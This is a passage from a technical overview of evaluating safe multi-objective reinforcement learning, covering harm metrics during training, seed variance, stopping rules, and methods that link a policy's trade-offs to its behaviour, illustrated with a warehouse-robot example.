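If no one has set the safety limit yet, it helps to show how the ranking of methods depends on it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of safe-learning tasks from operations research, plots each method's score against the relative importance of reward and safety. It also warns that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations, which sometimes favours methods with high rewards.

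### Whether the preference changes anything

An agent can score well on these measures without responding to the operator's preferences. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained two agents, MOPPO and PPO, on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three objectives. Only MOPPO took a preference vector as input. They ran MOPPO under 30 preferences and calculated the rank correlation between the weight on each objective and the return on it. A correlation of 1 means that the return always rises as the weight rises, and −1 means that the return always falls.

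| Game | Hypervolume, PPO | Hypervolume, MOPPO | MOPPO's rank correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

MOPPO had the higher hypervolume in two of the three games, even though users could not steer it by changing the objective weights. In Snake, its return on one objective tended to fall as the weight on that objective rose. If that objective were avoiding damage, an operator who raised its weight would get more accidents.

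Rank correlation can also be misleading. A robot that chooses perfectly between the corridor and the dock at eleven evenly spaced weights has a correlation of only 0.77 for speed, because it has only two routes and most changes in weight should not change its route.

### What a report should contain

The count of interaction should cover every step that the result depended on, including pretraining, tuning, demonstrations and final tests.

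For harm during training, the report should give the total violation,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(0,\ C^{\pi_t}-\tau\right)$$

where $C^{\pi_t}$ is the expected cost of the policy on run $t$ and τ is the limit. The maximum stops safe runs from cancelling out unsafe ones. Suppose a robot with a Lagrangian penalty makes 34 dock runs and then 170 corridor runs. Its average damage rate is exactly 0.05, so a plain average shows no violation, while the formula gives 34 × 0.25 = 8.5. The report should also give the number of incidents, about 10 here, because a policy within the limit can still cause damage.

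Each returned policy needs its own safety figure. If 19 of a front's 20 policies are harmless and one always takes the dock, the average damage rate is 0.015, which looks safe. To be 95% confident that one policy's damage rate is below 0.05, a tester needs 59 runs without an incident. To have the same confidence in all 20 at once, she needs 117 such runs of each, or 2,340 in total. Even then, a policy just under the limit will usually fail the test.

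Methods can rank very differently on reward and safety, so the report should show both rankings. In the CRAX tests of Tomilin and colleagues, which cover eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, PPOLag stayed within the cost limit in 96% of the 24 cases but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O had the highest such reward in eight cases but stayed within the limit in only 71%.

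An empty stretch on a plot of the front could be one that the agent searched without finding anything, one that the safety limit ruled out, or one that the agent never tried. The report should distinguish these cases, since an operator might ask for more training to fill a stretch that the agent never tried, but she would have to change the limit to fill one that it ruled out.

Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Tomilin and colleagues found that the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and that further runs narrowed it little. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. The tests of IPRO used five runs, so small differences in their results may be due to chance. Reports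 of harm should also include the worst run, since an average of 10 incidents per run can come from nine harmless runs and one with 100 incidents.

### What benchmark suites record

Some safety suites do measure harm during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite, as a test of whether agents can learn without sacrificing safety while they learn. CRAX also reports violations during training.

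But CRAX tasks have one reward and one cost, so they don't test whether an agent can learn a front. The suites that do test this focus on the quality of the result. *BEAVER* (2025) has built-in measures of a front's hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity (the average squared distance between neighbouring policies), but none of harm. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses hypervolume and acknowledges that this measure doesn't show how reliable a single answer to a preference is. Felten and colleagues provide experiment-tracking tools with their learning algorithms, so a researcher could add a damage signal to one of their environments and log it at every step.

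Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. Tomilin and colleagues ran their evaluation of hundreds of training runs in two weeks on one GPU, and estimate that it would have taken close to a year in Safety Gymnasium.

### When to stop

Once IPRO has found the corridor, the dock and the even mixture, its bound guarantees that any undiscovered policy is at most 1 better on each objective than some policy the robot already has. Preference weights sum to 1, so the weighted score can't improve by more than 1 per run either.

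If the robot will make 10,000 runs in service, all further searching can gain at most 10,000 points. If the warehouse would give up 50 points to avoid one incident, it should stop when it expects the next round of training to cause more than 200 incidents. It may want to stop much earlier, because the likely gain is less than 10,000 points. This calculation suits only damage that the warehouse is willing to trade for points, which excludes injuries.

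Methods such as C-MORL and PGMORL give no such bound, so designers usually stop when the hypervolume levels off. It can level off because the front is complete or because the search is stuck. With a population of only small variations on the corridor, it would level off near 18, and the search might never find the dock. The designer can restart from different policies, or train briefly for extreme preferences in a simulator, to see whether anything new appears. If nothing does, she can report how long the search went without improvement, but not that the front is complete.

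### Close on the front, far apart in behaviour

Even an accurate front doesn't show how each policy earns its returns. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the treasures lie to the left and right of the submarine. Two neighbouring policies on the front have nearly the same returns but send the submarine in opposite directions. If the waters on one side are off limits and the designer forgot to include this in the rewards, the operator can't tell from the front that one of the policies enters them.

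Their method looks for such pairs automatically:

1. It records 50 runs of each policy on the front.
2. It trains a neural network to compress each run's states and actions into three numbers, so that similar runs end up close together, and averages these numbers for each policy.
3. It checks whether policies that are neighbours on the front are also neighbours in behaviour.

For the third step it calculates two scores of the form

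$$1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\left(r(i,j)-k\right)$$

with $N$ policies and $k=2$ neighbours for each. For *continuity*, $j$ runs over the policies that are among the nearest to $i$ on the front but not in behaviour, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ when the others are sorted by how similarly they behave to $i$. *Trustworthiness* swaps the two, so it penalises policies that behave alike but lie far apart on the front. A score of 1 means that the neighbours match.

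| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Treasures along one smooth curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 objectives | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Individual pairs can be exceptions even when the average is high, so Mone and colleagues also plot each pair of neighbours' distance in behaviour against their distance on the front. Among the hopper's 160 policies, 50 and 51 stood out. On video, policy 50 lunges forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stays more upright and moves smoothly. For the running cheetah, the pair they picked out looked almost the same to a human observer.

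The behaviour distances are only approximate. With treasures along a smooth curve, all neighbouring policies should be equally far apart, but the network's distances between them ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. Averaging over runs is also a weakness when policies are random. If a robot takes the corridor on half its runs and the dock on the other half, its average falls between the two and describes none of its runs. The distances also don't show whether a difference is harmful, so someone who knows the site has to watch the flagged pairs.

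### Tracing a trade-off to behaviour

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to explain which pieces of behaviour produce a policy's trade-off. For each of three preferences, they recorded 25 episodes of a trained agent, with 5% random actions, and cut them into segments of 20 steps. They grouped similar segments into clusters and trained a smaller policy to imitate all of the data. Then they trained further policies, each with one cluster left out, and compared the returns. For the running cheetah with equal weights on speed and energy saving, the results were:

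| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

On video, cluster 0 consists of short, slow hops. Leaving it out raised speed by 34% and lowered energy saving by 15%, so the hops seem to be how the agent saves energy. (The paper's discussion reverses this result.) Cluster 2 consists of long, fast strides, and leaving it out had the opposite effect. Cluster 1 doesn't fit this pattern, because its strides also looked long and fast, but leaving it out raised speed by 24%.

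The imitating policy is not the original agent, which is one reason for caution. Even when trained on all the data, its speed return was 10% below the original's, so a change of that size after removing a cluster may mean little. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and that training a new policy for every cluster takes a lot of computation.

A designer could apply the same method to harm by recording damage as another return and checking which cluster's removal reduces it. She should do this in a simulator, because measuring a cluster's effect means running a policy trained without it. If the removed segments show the robot braking for people, that policy may not brake for them.
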